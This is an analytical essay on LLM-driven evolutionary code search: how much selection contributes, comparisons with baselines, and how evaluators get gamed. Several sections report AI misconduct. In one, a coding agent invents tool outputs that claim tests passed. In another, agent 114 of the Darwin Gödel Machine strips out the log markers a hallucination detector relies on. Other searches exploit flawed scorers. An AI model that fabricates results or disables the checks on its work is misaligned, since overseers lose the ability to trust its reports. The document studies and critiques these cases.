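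*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the add-on much further. Reinforcement learning on only 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on a set of school-level word problems from 76 to 91 percent. The training covered 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, or 90,000 answers in total. But the 13 trained parameters take up only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less than half of what 80 solved counts could carry.

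These numbers worked so well because the model could already solve most of the problems. With the same 13 parameters, the model reached only 83 percent when it was trained on example solutions. Morris and colleagues think that a model trained this way has to store incidental details of each solution along with the useful parts, while a reward separates the two. They also note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, and that Llama models needed more parameters to improve as much.

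*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that its author labels speculative, generalizes this explanation. A reward provides few bits, but all of them concern the task, unlike most of the many bits that predicting text provides. Those few bits are enough when the desired behaviour is only a small change from what the model already does, but not to learn a language from nothing.

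The same reasoning applies to program search. A few hundred bits of feedback can greatly change an agent's behaviour if the proposer already knows the necessary techniques, so a small bit count doesn't mean a search is harmless.

### What changes and what remains afterwards

Agent search changes only the scaffold, so its gains can carry over when the scaffold is used with another model. Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent on two models not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the starting agent.

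Reinforcement learning stores its gains in the model's weights, so whether they last depends on what the developers keep. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al.) trains a model on a single problem while searching for a solution. It uses thousands of graded samples and updates the weights repeatedly, but like AlphaEvolve, it outputs the best program it found, and the trained model has no further use.

### The same search with and without weight updates

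ThetaEvolve allows a direct comparison of the two processes because it can run the same search with a frozen model or with a reinforcement-learning update after each step. It is based on OpenEvolve and uses one small language model to propose programs. In each step, the system draws 32 parents from an archive of up to 10,000 programs, and the model writes 16 variants of each, for a total of 512 new programs.

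Wang and colleagues tested two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were packing 26 circles into a square, tightening bounds in two autocorrelation problems, and filling a 29×29 matrix with +1s and −1s to maximize its determinant. The table shows the average best score over three runs, with an arrow to show whether higher or lower is better.

| Task | Model size | Weight updates | Frozen, same number of programs | Frozen, longer run | Programs (shorter / longer run) |
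|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing ↑ | 1.5B | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 | 102,400 / 307,200 |
| Third autocorrelation problem ↓ | 1.5B | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 | 102,400 / 307,200 |
| Determinant ↑ | 1.5B | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 | 51,200 / 153,600 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 8B | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 | 33,280 / 51,200 |
| Third autocorrelation problem ↓ | 8B | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 | 33,280 / 51,200 |
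| Second autocorrelation problem ↑ | 8B | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 | 33,280 / 51,200 |
| Determinant ↑ | 8B | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 | 33,280 / 51,200 |

With the same number of programs, weight updates improved the average in all seven comparisons. They also beat the longer frozen run in six. The exception was the small model on the determinant task, where a frozen model with three times as many programs had a slightly better average, although the best single run still came from training. Each setting had only three runs, and some results overlap. On the second autocorrelation problem, for example, the weakest run with training scored below two of the three frozen runs. Training also requires extra computation, which matching the number of programs does not account for.

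The small model's circle-packing result is the clearest. Tripling the number of programs, which would add 1.6 bits if the draws were independent, raised the frozen model's average by only 0.07. Updating the weights raised the average by 0.32 with no additional programs.

When the reward depended only on producing a properly formatted edit, training did no better than leaving the model frozen, so the gains did not come from tidier output. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze a partly trained model from the best circle-packing run and used it in a new search. It improved faster than the original model and had better average results on tasks it had never trained on. The model had learned something about improving programs in general, and a trained model that works on other tasks could transfer bad behavior to them as well as good.

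When the model was trained without an archive, using only variants of the initial program rather than building on its later successes, it did much worse than a frozen model with an archive.

TTT-Discover showed the same pattern on the kernel task. All four results used 25,600 samples. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| | No archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 µs | 2,061 µs |
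| Weight updates | 5,274 µs | 1,203 µs |

Weight updates made the best kernel only 1.5 percent faster without an archive, but cut its running time by 42 percent with one. Each figure comes from the best kernel in a run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

The result also depended on the training objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one that favours the few best programs, since the goal is a single excellent solution. With the standard objective, which raises the average reward, the archive and weight updates together reached only 1,986 microseconds, barely better than the frozen model.

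Their training method also has a built-in measure of selection. The system writes 64 programs from each parent and gives more weight to those with higher scores, until the KL divergence from equal weights is ln 2, or one bit. This is as selective as discarding the worse half of the group. A run makes 400 such adjustments, eight in each of 50 steps, and costs about $500. If they all pushed in the same direction, they could add up to far more than the 14.6 bits gained by keeping the best of 25,600 independent samples. But the model doesn't necessarily move the full distance at each step, so the total of 400 bits doesn't measure how far it changed.

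Newer systems can also combine a frozen model with a trained one. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes Guidance-TTT, which trains only a small model to suggest high-level changes. This saves the compute needed to train the much larger model that writes the complete solutions.

### What a count of bits leaves out

A bit count measures how far a search has moved from what its proposer would write anyway, not how good the proposer was to begin with. A program that a strong model writes once in 80 attempts takes 6.3 bits to find, but the same program takes 20.9 bits with a weaker model that writes it once in two million attempts. Switching to a model that is a thousand times as likely to write good programs therefore has about the same effect as 10 bits of selection.

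In circle packing, the search that tried the most programs had by far the worst result. ThetaEvolve's frozen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.10 after 307,200 programs, while its frozen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 2.635 after 33,280, with the same starting program and prompts. ShinkaEvolve, which used a group of larger commercial models, reached about the same level as the 8-billion-parameter model within 150 evaluations. If we counted each budget as independent draws, the three searches would have 18.2, 15.0 and 7.2 bits of selection. ShinkaEvolve differs from ThetaEvolve in other ways too, but the two ThetaEvolve searches differ only in the model and the number of programs.

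*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience with OpenEvolve. The team looked for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible, but no three rows and three columns with ones at all nine crossings. Most searches ran for about 300 iterations and cost between $15 and $30. The team found the exact maximum in three cases and lower bounds in 41 others.

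Each search began with two cheaper models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later replaced Sonnet with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Bhan and colleagues report that the cheaper models could design a sound basic program but that the last improvements required the stronger one. Opus always started from programs that the cheaper models had already improved, so the experiment can't show how much of the final gain was due to Opus alone.

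A bit count also omits any search that takes place inside a candidate, and it doesn't distinguish real improvement from a lucky score.

The proposer's knowledge matters as much for loopholes as for good solutions. If a model has read about a way to game a certain kind of test and tries it in one program out of ten, finding the trick takes only 3.3 bits of optimization, and even a search with 80 independent candidates would almost certainly produce it. If the model would write the same trick only once in a million programs, a search of that size probably wouldn't find it unless partial versions also raised the score.

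## How much of the result is due to the search itself?

A high score in an evolutionary search can come from the proposer's existing knowledge, from how people set up the problem, or from selection among candidates. Only the contribution of selection grows with the number of candidates. On many mathematical problems, the proposer and the set-up explain most of the score, and simple random sampling scores nearly as well as elaborate evolution with the same budget. Selection and feedback matter more on problems that reward many rounds of revision, and in some kinds of agent search.

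Comparing a system with a random search on the same budget would show how much of the result is due to the search itself, but developers often skip this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None of the 27 included the comparison.

### Removing parts of FunSearch

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed one component of FunSearch at a time and repeated the search for the admissible set of 3,003 vectors, running each version five times.

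| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | – | 2 of 5 |
| Without merging | the prompt shows one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| Less diversity | one island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| Without evolution | every program comes from the initial prompt | 0 of 5 |
| Without the skeleton | the model writes code for the whole ordered list of vectors | 0 of 5 |

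Removing evolution or the skeleton hurt performance the most. Without evolution, the method picks the best of *N* independent candidates, so the drop is direct evidence that building on earlier programs helped. People wrote the skeleton, so its contribution is not due to the search.

People contributed a second restriction. In its original form, FunSearch could not find the 3,003-vector set. On a smaller problem, three of five runs had found a full set, and all three sets had a symmetry that fewer than 1 percent of such sets share. The researchers noticed this pattern and limited the larger search to symmetric sets, which allowed it to succeed.

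The version that used random edits instead of a language model did far worse, even though it generated 50 million programs. If those programs are counted as independent draws, they amount to 4.6 more bits of selection than a successful run. The team had also tuned the random edits so that they could reach some of FunSearch's best programs.

These tests can't show what percentage of the result each component contributes, because the components depend on one another. For example, a skeleton is useless without a proposer that can fill it in.

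### Random sampling with a stronger model

The model that proposed programs in FunSearch was weak by current standards, and evolution may matter less when the model writes better first drafts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models for all three.

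The first baseline samples programs independently from one prompt and keeps the best. The second generates programs in batches of 20 and adds three working programs from the previous batch to each prompt. It picks those three at random, so a higher score doesn't make a program more likely to be picked.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on two. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. An earlier workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues), had reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems. For the full paper, the team tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the default version could not compete, and this tuning may explain part of the drop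 from eight to four.

The comparison is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. The methods' results also differed widely on one problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

ShinkaEvolve's programs were slightly cheaper than the baselines', and $20 paid for 500 to 800 of them. The baselines did only slightly worse when the team compared the methods at equal numbers of programs instead of equal cost. On ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

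Independent sampling did worse in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours. It matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of ten tasks, while the batch method did so on six. Both baselines needed an extra debugging step because first drafts almost never ran without errors.

### Hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert advice. It gives the best known result, suggests placing larger circles near the centre and names a suitable optimization library. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced ShinkaEvolve's published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

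The same advice didn't help the baselines. Random sampling scored 2.626 with it and 2.632 without it, and the batch method scored 2.621 with it and 2.636 without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct errors their own system tended to make. A comparison that gives each system a different prompt may therefore measure the effect of the prompts rather than the search.

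Changing how a problem is formulated can matter even more. One of the nine problems concerns how early a function and its Fourier transform can both become permanently non-negative. AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the study matched it. The researchers then allowed a larger family of functions and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by about 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 for the search within the old one.

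AlphaEvolve's users also describe how it depends on people. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem, and found that the choice of verifier strongly affected the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months learning which constraints and scoring rules led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The estimates of hours and months can both be right if most of the months went into learning how to use the system.

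Human work after a search can also improve the result. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians want the smallest such set. For a three-dimensional grid with *q*³ points, AlphaEvolve found a construction that appeared to leave out about 8*q*² points. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) reports that inspecting this construction led people to a better bound, which none of the search's candidates contained. They realized that a simple probabilistic argument could leave out about 2*q*² log *q* points, which is more than 8*q*² when *q* is large.

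### What changes during a run

A final score doesn't show which steps of a run produced it. Pelleriti and colleagues looked for those steps in the 121 runs of EvoTrace. The winning lineages were typically only four to six edits long.

A language model labeled every edit, and its labels largely matched human labels on a sample of 200. The most common type of edit was tuning numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added an external library and 1.6 times as high for changes to the program's overall structure.

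Much of the editing also restored deleted code. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

To find out how much of the gain came from numerical tuning, the team took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs. A language model identified each program's adjustable constants, typically six, and suggested a range for each. The team then tried 24 combinations with Bayesian optimization, a standard tuning method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings.

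Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

On these problems, tuning with 24 evaluations could therefore often replace the later part of an evolutionary run, but not the whole run, because evolution had produced the programs that the team tuned. The result shows that late model calls added little, but it doesn't show the same about feedback, because the tuning also relied on the evaluator's scores.

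In another experiment, the team took the prompts that had led to 36 new best programs and sent each one to a model ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, but they typically reached 76 percent of the original score. A model could therefore achieve much of each breakthrough from the prompt, although the prompt already contained programs that earlier selection had kept.

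### Comparisons at equal cost

Evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, so each new candidate takes many tokens to generate. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved candidate used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. They compared each of three evolution systems with independent sampling on five tasks, making 15 comparisons at equal token use.

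After the team removed programs that had gamed the scorer, evolution led by 5 percent or less in 11 comparisons and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Edits to a good solution kept improving it on that problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was almost as good.

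Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of candidates changed the result less than the paper's title suggests. With the gamed programs removed, this change cut evolution's average lead from 9 to 7 percent. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget compared, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so a comparison at larger budgets would probably favour evolution.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested revision separately from the use of an archive. Each method had 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 programming-contest problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the proposer. The table shows the average contest rating, where higher is better.

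| Method | Programs tested per problem | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, keep the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| Short rounds of revision, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| Short rounds of revision, most from the best program so far (FlashEvolve) | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1,402 |

The method with the most candidates came second to last. The best method wrote a program, revised it using the test results for up to six turns and then started over. Feedback on the current program helped on these problems, but starting most rounds from the best program so far gave no clear further gain. ShinkaEvolve tested fewer programs because its archive made each prompt longer, and it also gained less from each program. Even with twice the tokens, it remained 108 points behind FlashEvolve.

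Evolution did better in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks. With 64 proposals per run, all three evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The study matched the number of proposals but not the number of tokens, so evolution may have had a larger budget.

### Selection in agent search

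The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some of the strongest evidence that selection contributes to the result. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, each of which changes which agent edits the code or how the system chooses a parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
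| Parent is always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the system always built on its latest working agent, it gained almost nothing. Building on the best agent instead added about 16 points on each benchmark, and sometimes building on weaker agents added another 8 to 10. The winning lineage on SWE-bench included two agents that scored below their parents, so a search that built only on the best agent would have been unlikely to follow it.

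Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the reduced versions vary as little, luck alone is unlikely to explain the gaps. But the study didn't test a version that makes 80 independent changes to the starting agent and keeps the best, so we can't tell how much of the gain required building on earlier changes.

Luo and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects. They ran scaffold evolution without scores and kept the last working program, which averaged 0.504 on held-out tasks with ShinkaEvolve and 0.591 with AdaEvolve, another evolution system. Adding a knockout stage at the end raised these averages to 0.678 and 0.640. Full feedback during the search gave 0.697 and 0.709.

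Choosing well at the end therefore accounted for about 90 percent of the total gain with ShinkaEvolve but about 40 percent with AdaEvolve. These shares are rough because the results without scores varied greatly on one of the four benchmarks. Still, a search can do much of its selecting after generating every candidate.

Selection helps only if the scores are reliable. Gideoni and colleagues also used ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and random sampling to search for agents that solve competition mathematics problems. The chosen agents lost more than 10 percent in accuracy on the next year's competition, and all did worse than a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts at the same question.

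When the team tested the agents ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 49 percent chance of beating the agent found by random sampling, so the earlier differences had mostly been luck. When the team retested the most promising agents before choosing one, random sampling found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

Search could probably improve the Darwin Gödel Machine more than the mathematics agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent had only two basic tools, and the search could rewrite all of its code, whereas the mathematics agents could only arrange up to ten calls to the same small model.

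### What a candidate count measures

Systems that use different proposers or set-ups can't be ranked by candidate count. Even with both fixed, an extra bit of selection, meaning a doubling of the number of candidates, may not improve the best score. In Oved and colleagues' study, the last doubling of independent samples raised the best score by 3.6 percent on a data-transfer task, 1.4 percent on the Heilbronn problem and 0.00 percent on circle packing.

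The result also depends on how the proposals are divided into runs, which the same team had studied earlier in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). With about 800 proposals for a scheduling task, a system called EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. With up to 8,000 proposals available, EvoX reached its best expected score after 32 runs of 60 iterations, or 1,920 proposals, so the other 6,080 would have added nothing.

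When a search keeps restoring code it has already tried, the evaluation count overstates how many distinct opportunities it had to find a loophole. The chance of success at each opportunity depends on the human-written evaluator as well as the proposer.

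## What happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment?

In an experiment separate from their main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a coding agent from inventing the results of tools it had never run. The highest-scoring agent had stopped writing the log markers that the evaluator used to detect invented results, without solving the underlying problem. It is unclear from the published code whether a model meant to evade the check or disabled it by accident during an ordinary clean-up.

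### Invented tool calls

A coding agent normally requests a tool in a set format, and the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the language model. The agents in this experiment ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote both the request and a made-up result as ordinary text, and no tool ran.

In one example from the paper, the model wrote that it had run six tests of a database feature in Django, a Python framework for websites. It invented output showing that all six passed in 0.001 seconds. It then described what each test had verified and wrote that the speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program.

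Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, reports in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log stayed in the text the model read, so the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests. SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code, so an invented pass earns no points there, although the article presents the episode as a case of the system hacking its reward function. The error makes the agent worse at its task, and the team wanted the search to remove it.

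### How the score worked

Zhang and colleagues kept the settings of the main SWE-bench run but changed the score and tested each agent on only three tasks. For each task, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Without the second requirement, an agent could have earned a perfect score by never mentioning tools. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

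To detect made-up tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran, and the evaluator searched for those markers in the model's own text. A model that makes up a tool call may copy the format of earlier calls, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text suggests that it made up the call.

The team hid the checking code from the coding agent, but the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers, because that code was part of the agent itself. The evaluator therefore relied on evidence that each candidate produced about itself, and the markers' only protection was an instruction to leave them alone.

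The team considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool results on one task is likely to do so on others. The score is still a rough measure. An agent that invented results on 30 percent of tasks, independently of one another, would complete all three without inventing any 34 percent of the time. If an agent's behavior is as similar across tasks as the team expected, the second and third tasks add little information to the first.

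### Agents 96 and 114

The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored an average of 1.67, the second-highest result. If each point was all or nothing, the agent must have earned full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. The evaluator would then have detected no invented tool use on any task, but on one task the agent would have made at least one model call without using a tool.

Zhang and colleagues regard agent 96 as a partial solution reached without objective hacking. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, which made invented tool calls easier to detect. The search then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text when the agent determined that no tool had run.

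Deleting the text before the model rereads it helps because the false result can no longer mislead the model. Deleting it only from the log would hide the fault from the evaluator without helping the agent. The paper reports no tests of agent 96 on other tasks or with a second detection method, so it is unclear how much the agent's behaviour improved.

Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 only two modifications after the starting agent. The second changed the function that exchanges messages with Claude. The old code recorded each real tool call in three log entries, each labelled with a marker, for the tool's name, input and result. The new code put these three items into a single record called "tool_invocation" and removed the marker from the entry for the model's response to the result.

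The log still contained the details of real tool calls, but the markers were gone. A model that imitated an earlier call would no longer have a marker to copy, so the evaluator had no markers to detect even though the agent was still inventing tool results.

Removing the markers doesn't fully explain the perfect score, because agent 114 also needed the second point on every task. The paper does not describe how the evaluator recognized real tool use without the markers. The evaluator may have used another record, or the check may have passed by default when it found no marked entries.

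### Clean-up or deliberate bypass?

The developers' two accounts of the case differ. In the paper, they write that removing the markers effectively bypassed the detection function, and they report no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. In Sakana AI's article, they write of "sabotaging" the function and of a model "attempting to cheat", and they report that agents removed the markers "in some cases", while the paper documents only one.

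The code itself is consistent with an innocent explanation. A comment above the new record reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and programmers often replace loose log entries with structured ones. The change may even have been meant to fix the problem. If the model invented tool calls by copying the labelled entries, a new log format might have given it less to copy. In that case, the evaluator gave a perfect score to a fix that didn't work.

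The same comment shows that whichever model wrote the edit knew it was replacing the markers, despite the instruction to keep them. A model that understood the markers' purpose and was trying to raise the score could have written the same code and comment.

Intent is also harder to establish because OpenAI's o1 wrote the feature requests, while the parent agents that implemented them ran on Claude. The paper prints the code behind agent 114 but not the request. If the request was for a structured log, Claude may simply have followed it. The paper does not specify whether o1 had access to the checking code, as it did to the private tests in the main run.

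If the missing request asked for more readable logs, that would support the innocent reading, while a mention of the detector would point to a deliberate bypass. Claude's output during the edit might also show whether it considered the instruction about the markers. Zhang and colleagues link to a folder of all the model outputs from the paper's experiments, so both records may be public.

Repeating the edit under controlled conditions would be more convincing than a model's stated reasons, which may not drive its behaviour. Researchers could give the same parent agent the same request many times and, in half of the trials, tell it that the markers no longer affect the score. Removing the markers equally often in both halves would suggest a habit of programming style, while removing them mainly when they affected the score would suggest a response to the evaluator.

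The team found that objective hacking occurred more often when the agent could see the checking functions. A preference for tidy logs should not depend on whether that code is visible, so some of the other hacks probably used it. But an agent that can see the checking code may also be able to edit it, which would create more chances to break it by accident. The paper doesn't report how many runs or hacks there were with the code visible or hidden, so the size of the difference is unknown. The difference is also weak evidence about agent 114, which appeared in a run with the code hidden.

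### How much search did the exploit take?

If the agents' numbers follow the order of their creation, the exploit appeared within about 114 candidates. Choosing one of 114 takes 6.8 bits of selection. A single edit removed all the markers, so the exploit did not depend on a series of partial versions that each raised the score. One of the two models could produce that edit in one attempt, and the search only had to make enough attempts and score the results.

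The trick may not have spread any further, because the Darwin Gödel Machine does not let an agent with a perfect score become a parent. If the team adapted this rule to the new scale, agent 114 had no descendants. An agent whose loophole raised its score only to 1.67 could still have become a parent, and its high score would have made it a likely choice.

Zhang and colleagues describe a single run of this experiment and print one example of an exploit. They do not report how many of the other agents they checked for similar tricks, so one exploit in 150 candidates is not a reliable estimate of how often such searches produce one. Sakana AI credits the discovery of the exploit to the archive, which records every change along a lineage. A reviewer who starts with the best agents will quickly find an exploit that earns a perfect score, but could miss one that adds only a fraction of a point.

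Both models date from 2024, which also limits how far the result applies today. Newer models may follow an instruction about markers more reliably or find less obvious ways around a check.

### Later work by the same group

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can rewrite both the code that performs the task and the procedure that proposes changes. They tested it on coding, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, designing rewards for a simulated robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They ran each method five times. None of these tasks tested for invented tool calls. In their safety discussion, they name evaluation gaming as a risk but describe no observed case.

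A score can mislead even without hacking. The system's reported accuracy on held-out paper review tasks rose from 0 to 71 percent, but the starting agent had scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Part of the increase therefore came from learning to format answers correctly.

The evaluator in the new system depends less on records the agent keeps about itself. In paper review, for example, it compares the agent's decision with the conference's actual decision, so changing a log format would not raise the score. Agents also cannot edit the evaluator or the task data, a restriction meant partly to prevent gaming.

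For paper review and mathematics grading, the team chose parents by their scores on separate validation tasks rather than on the training tasks, whose results the agents could read. The coding and robotics tasks had no such separation. The team also held back tasks for the final test, but they acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming its training score.

Other changes gave the system more freedom. Every agent in the archive can now become a parent, including one with a perfect score, so agents could pass on an exploit like agent 114's. In a preliminary experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, but not the evaluator. They replaced random choice with rules that balanced high scores against exploration. The average test score was 0.491 with these rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the researchers' rule, but the differences were not statistically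 significant.

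## What other evaluators have been gamed, and how?

Researchers have reported objective hacking in mathematical search, cache compression, code for graphics chips and self-improving scaffolds. The evaluators had one of four flaws: they approximated a condition instead of checking it exactly, left out a condition, depended on an unreliable language model, or ran where the candidate's code could interfere with them. Most of the false scores were discovered because they were impossible or suspiciously close to a known limit.

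### Approximate checks

Many mathematical conditions apply to infinitely many points, but a program can test only finitely many. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve, which was to find a function *f* that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. To score *f*, one integrates *f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*) over *x* for every shift *t* between 0 and 1, then divides the smallest result by the square of the integral of |*f*|. Mathematicians had already proved that the score can't exceed 0.411, and the best known function reached 0.37.

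The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, by sampling a function at a limited number of points and assuming that it behaves smoothly in between. Suppose the evaluator samples every 0.01. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else has no area under it, but the evaluator would report an area of about 1 for every unit of length.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method. The evaluator also tried thousands of simple transformations of each proposed function, which probably gave the search many more chances to find an integration error. The paper calls the resulting scores impossibly high but doesn't list them. The team did not repeat the search with a better evaluator, so there is no corrected score.

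A second case involved triangles in networks, meaning sets of three points that are all connected to one another. A network with many connections must contain some triangles, and Razborov had already proved the minimum share of triangles for every share of connections. The team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could recover his curve. Each candidate produced 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network as a point, with connections on the horizontal axis and triangles on the vertical axis, then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better.

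AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the proven optimum. All of its networks were valid, but the straight lines between them ran below Razborov's curve, which bulges upward between certain points. A network with half of all possible connections can be free of triangles, and one with two-thirds must have at least 22.2 percent of all possible triangles. Halfway between them, a straight line gives 11.1 percent, while Razborov's formula gives 11.9 percent. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

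The team replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold between any two points, and the search then converged on the correct curve. They could recognize the error because they already knew the answer, but on an open problem they could have mistaken a result of the same flaw for a discovery.

A score can be calculated correctly and still mislead. In another problem, the goal was to find sets of *N* numbers, in a form of modular arithmetic, whose pairwise sums and products take few different values. Mathematicians want to know how this count grows as *N* becomes very large, and a measurement at one size is only a proxy for that growth. In the best known constructions, the count grows like *N*^1.5. AlphaEvolve found sets of about 30,000 numbers that did slightly better, but Georgiev and colleagues analysed the program and concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the sets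 and would become negligible for larger ones.

The search also optimizes the score when the prompt describes a different goal. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works on square grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all of those sizes. On other sizes, the program the team tested was only sometimes optimal. This is closer to overfitting than to hacking, because the program solved the cases it was scored on.

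A surprising result can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which constants satisfied an inequality, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested a slightly larger range. When they inspected its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked the effect of one of their own conditions. They then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

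### Missing conditions on the output

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Poudel and colleagues, who evolved rules for shrinking a language model's KV cache. Each candidate scores the tokens of a long text by importance and lists which to keep. The team tested the final programs on RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as finding a fact in a long text, and required them to discard 88 percent of the cache.

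Two of the four runs in one series each produced a program that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Such a small drop seemed suspicious for such heavy compression, so the team checked which tokens the programs kept and found that both kept all of them.

The cause was a small change to one line of Python. The original line was:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

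The evolved version was:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)`

The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions in a list so that the *k* positions with the highest scores come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those *k*. Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have scores of 5, 1, 9, 3 and 7, and the program may keep two. The function might return the order 1, 3, 0, 4, 2, and `[-k:]` would then keep tokens 4 and 2, which have the two highest scores. If `[-k:]` is omitted, the program keeps all five tokens.

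This mistake is easy to make, because the code still runs and returns a valid list of positions. The evaluator never compared the length of the list with the number of tokens allowed. It scored only the model's answers, and a model with its full cache nearly always answers better than one with a compressed cache.

The team restored the missing ending in both programs and retested them. The table compares the results with the rule the study presents as its main result and the best existing method in the same test.

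| Program | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache, no compression | 95.7 | – |
| Evolved program from the first affected run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolved program from the second affected run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| The study's main rule | 84.6 | – |
| AdaSnapKV, the best existing method | 70.6 | – |

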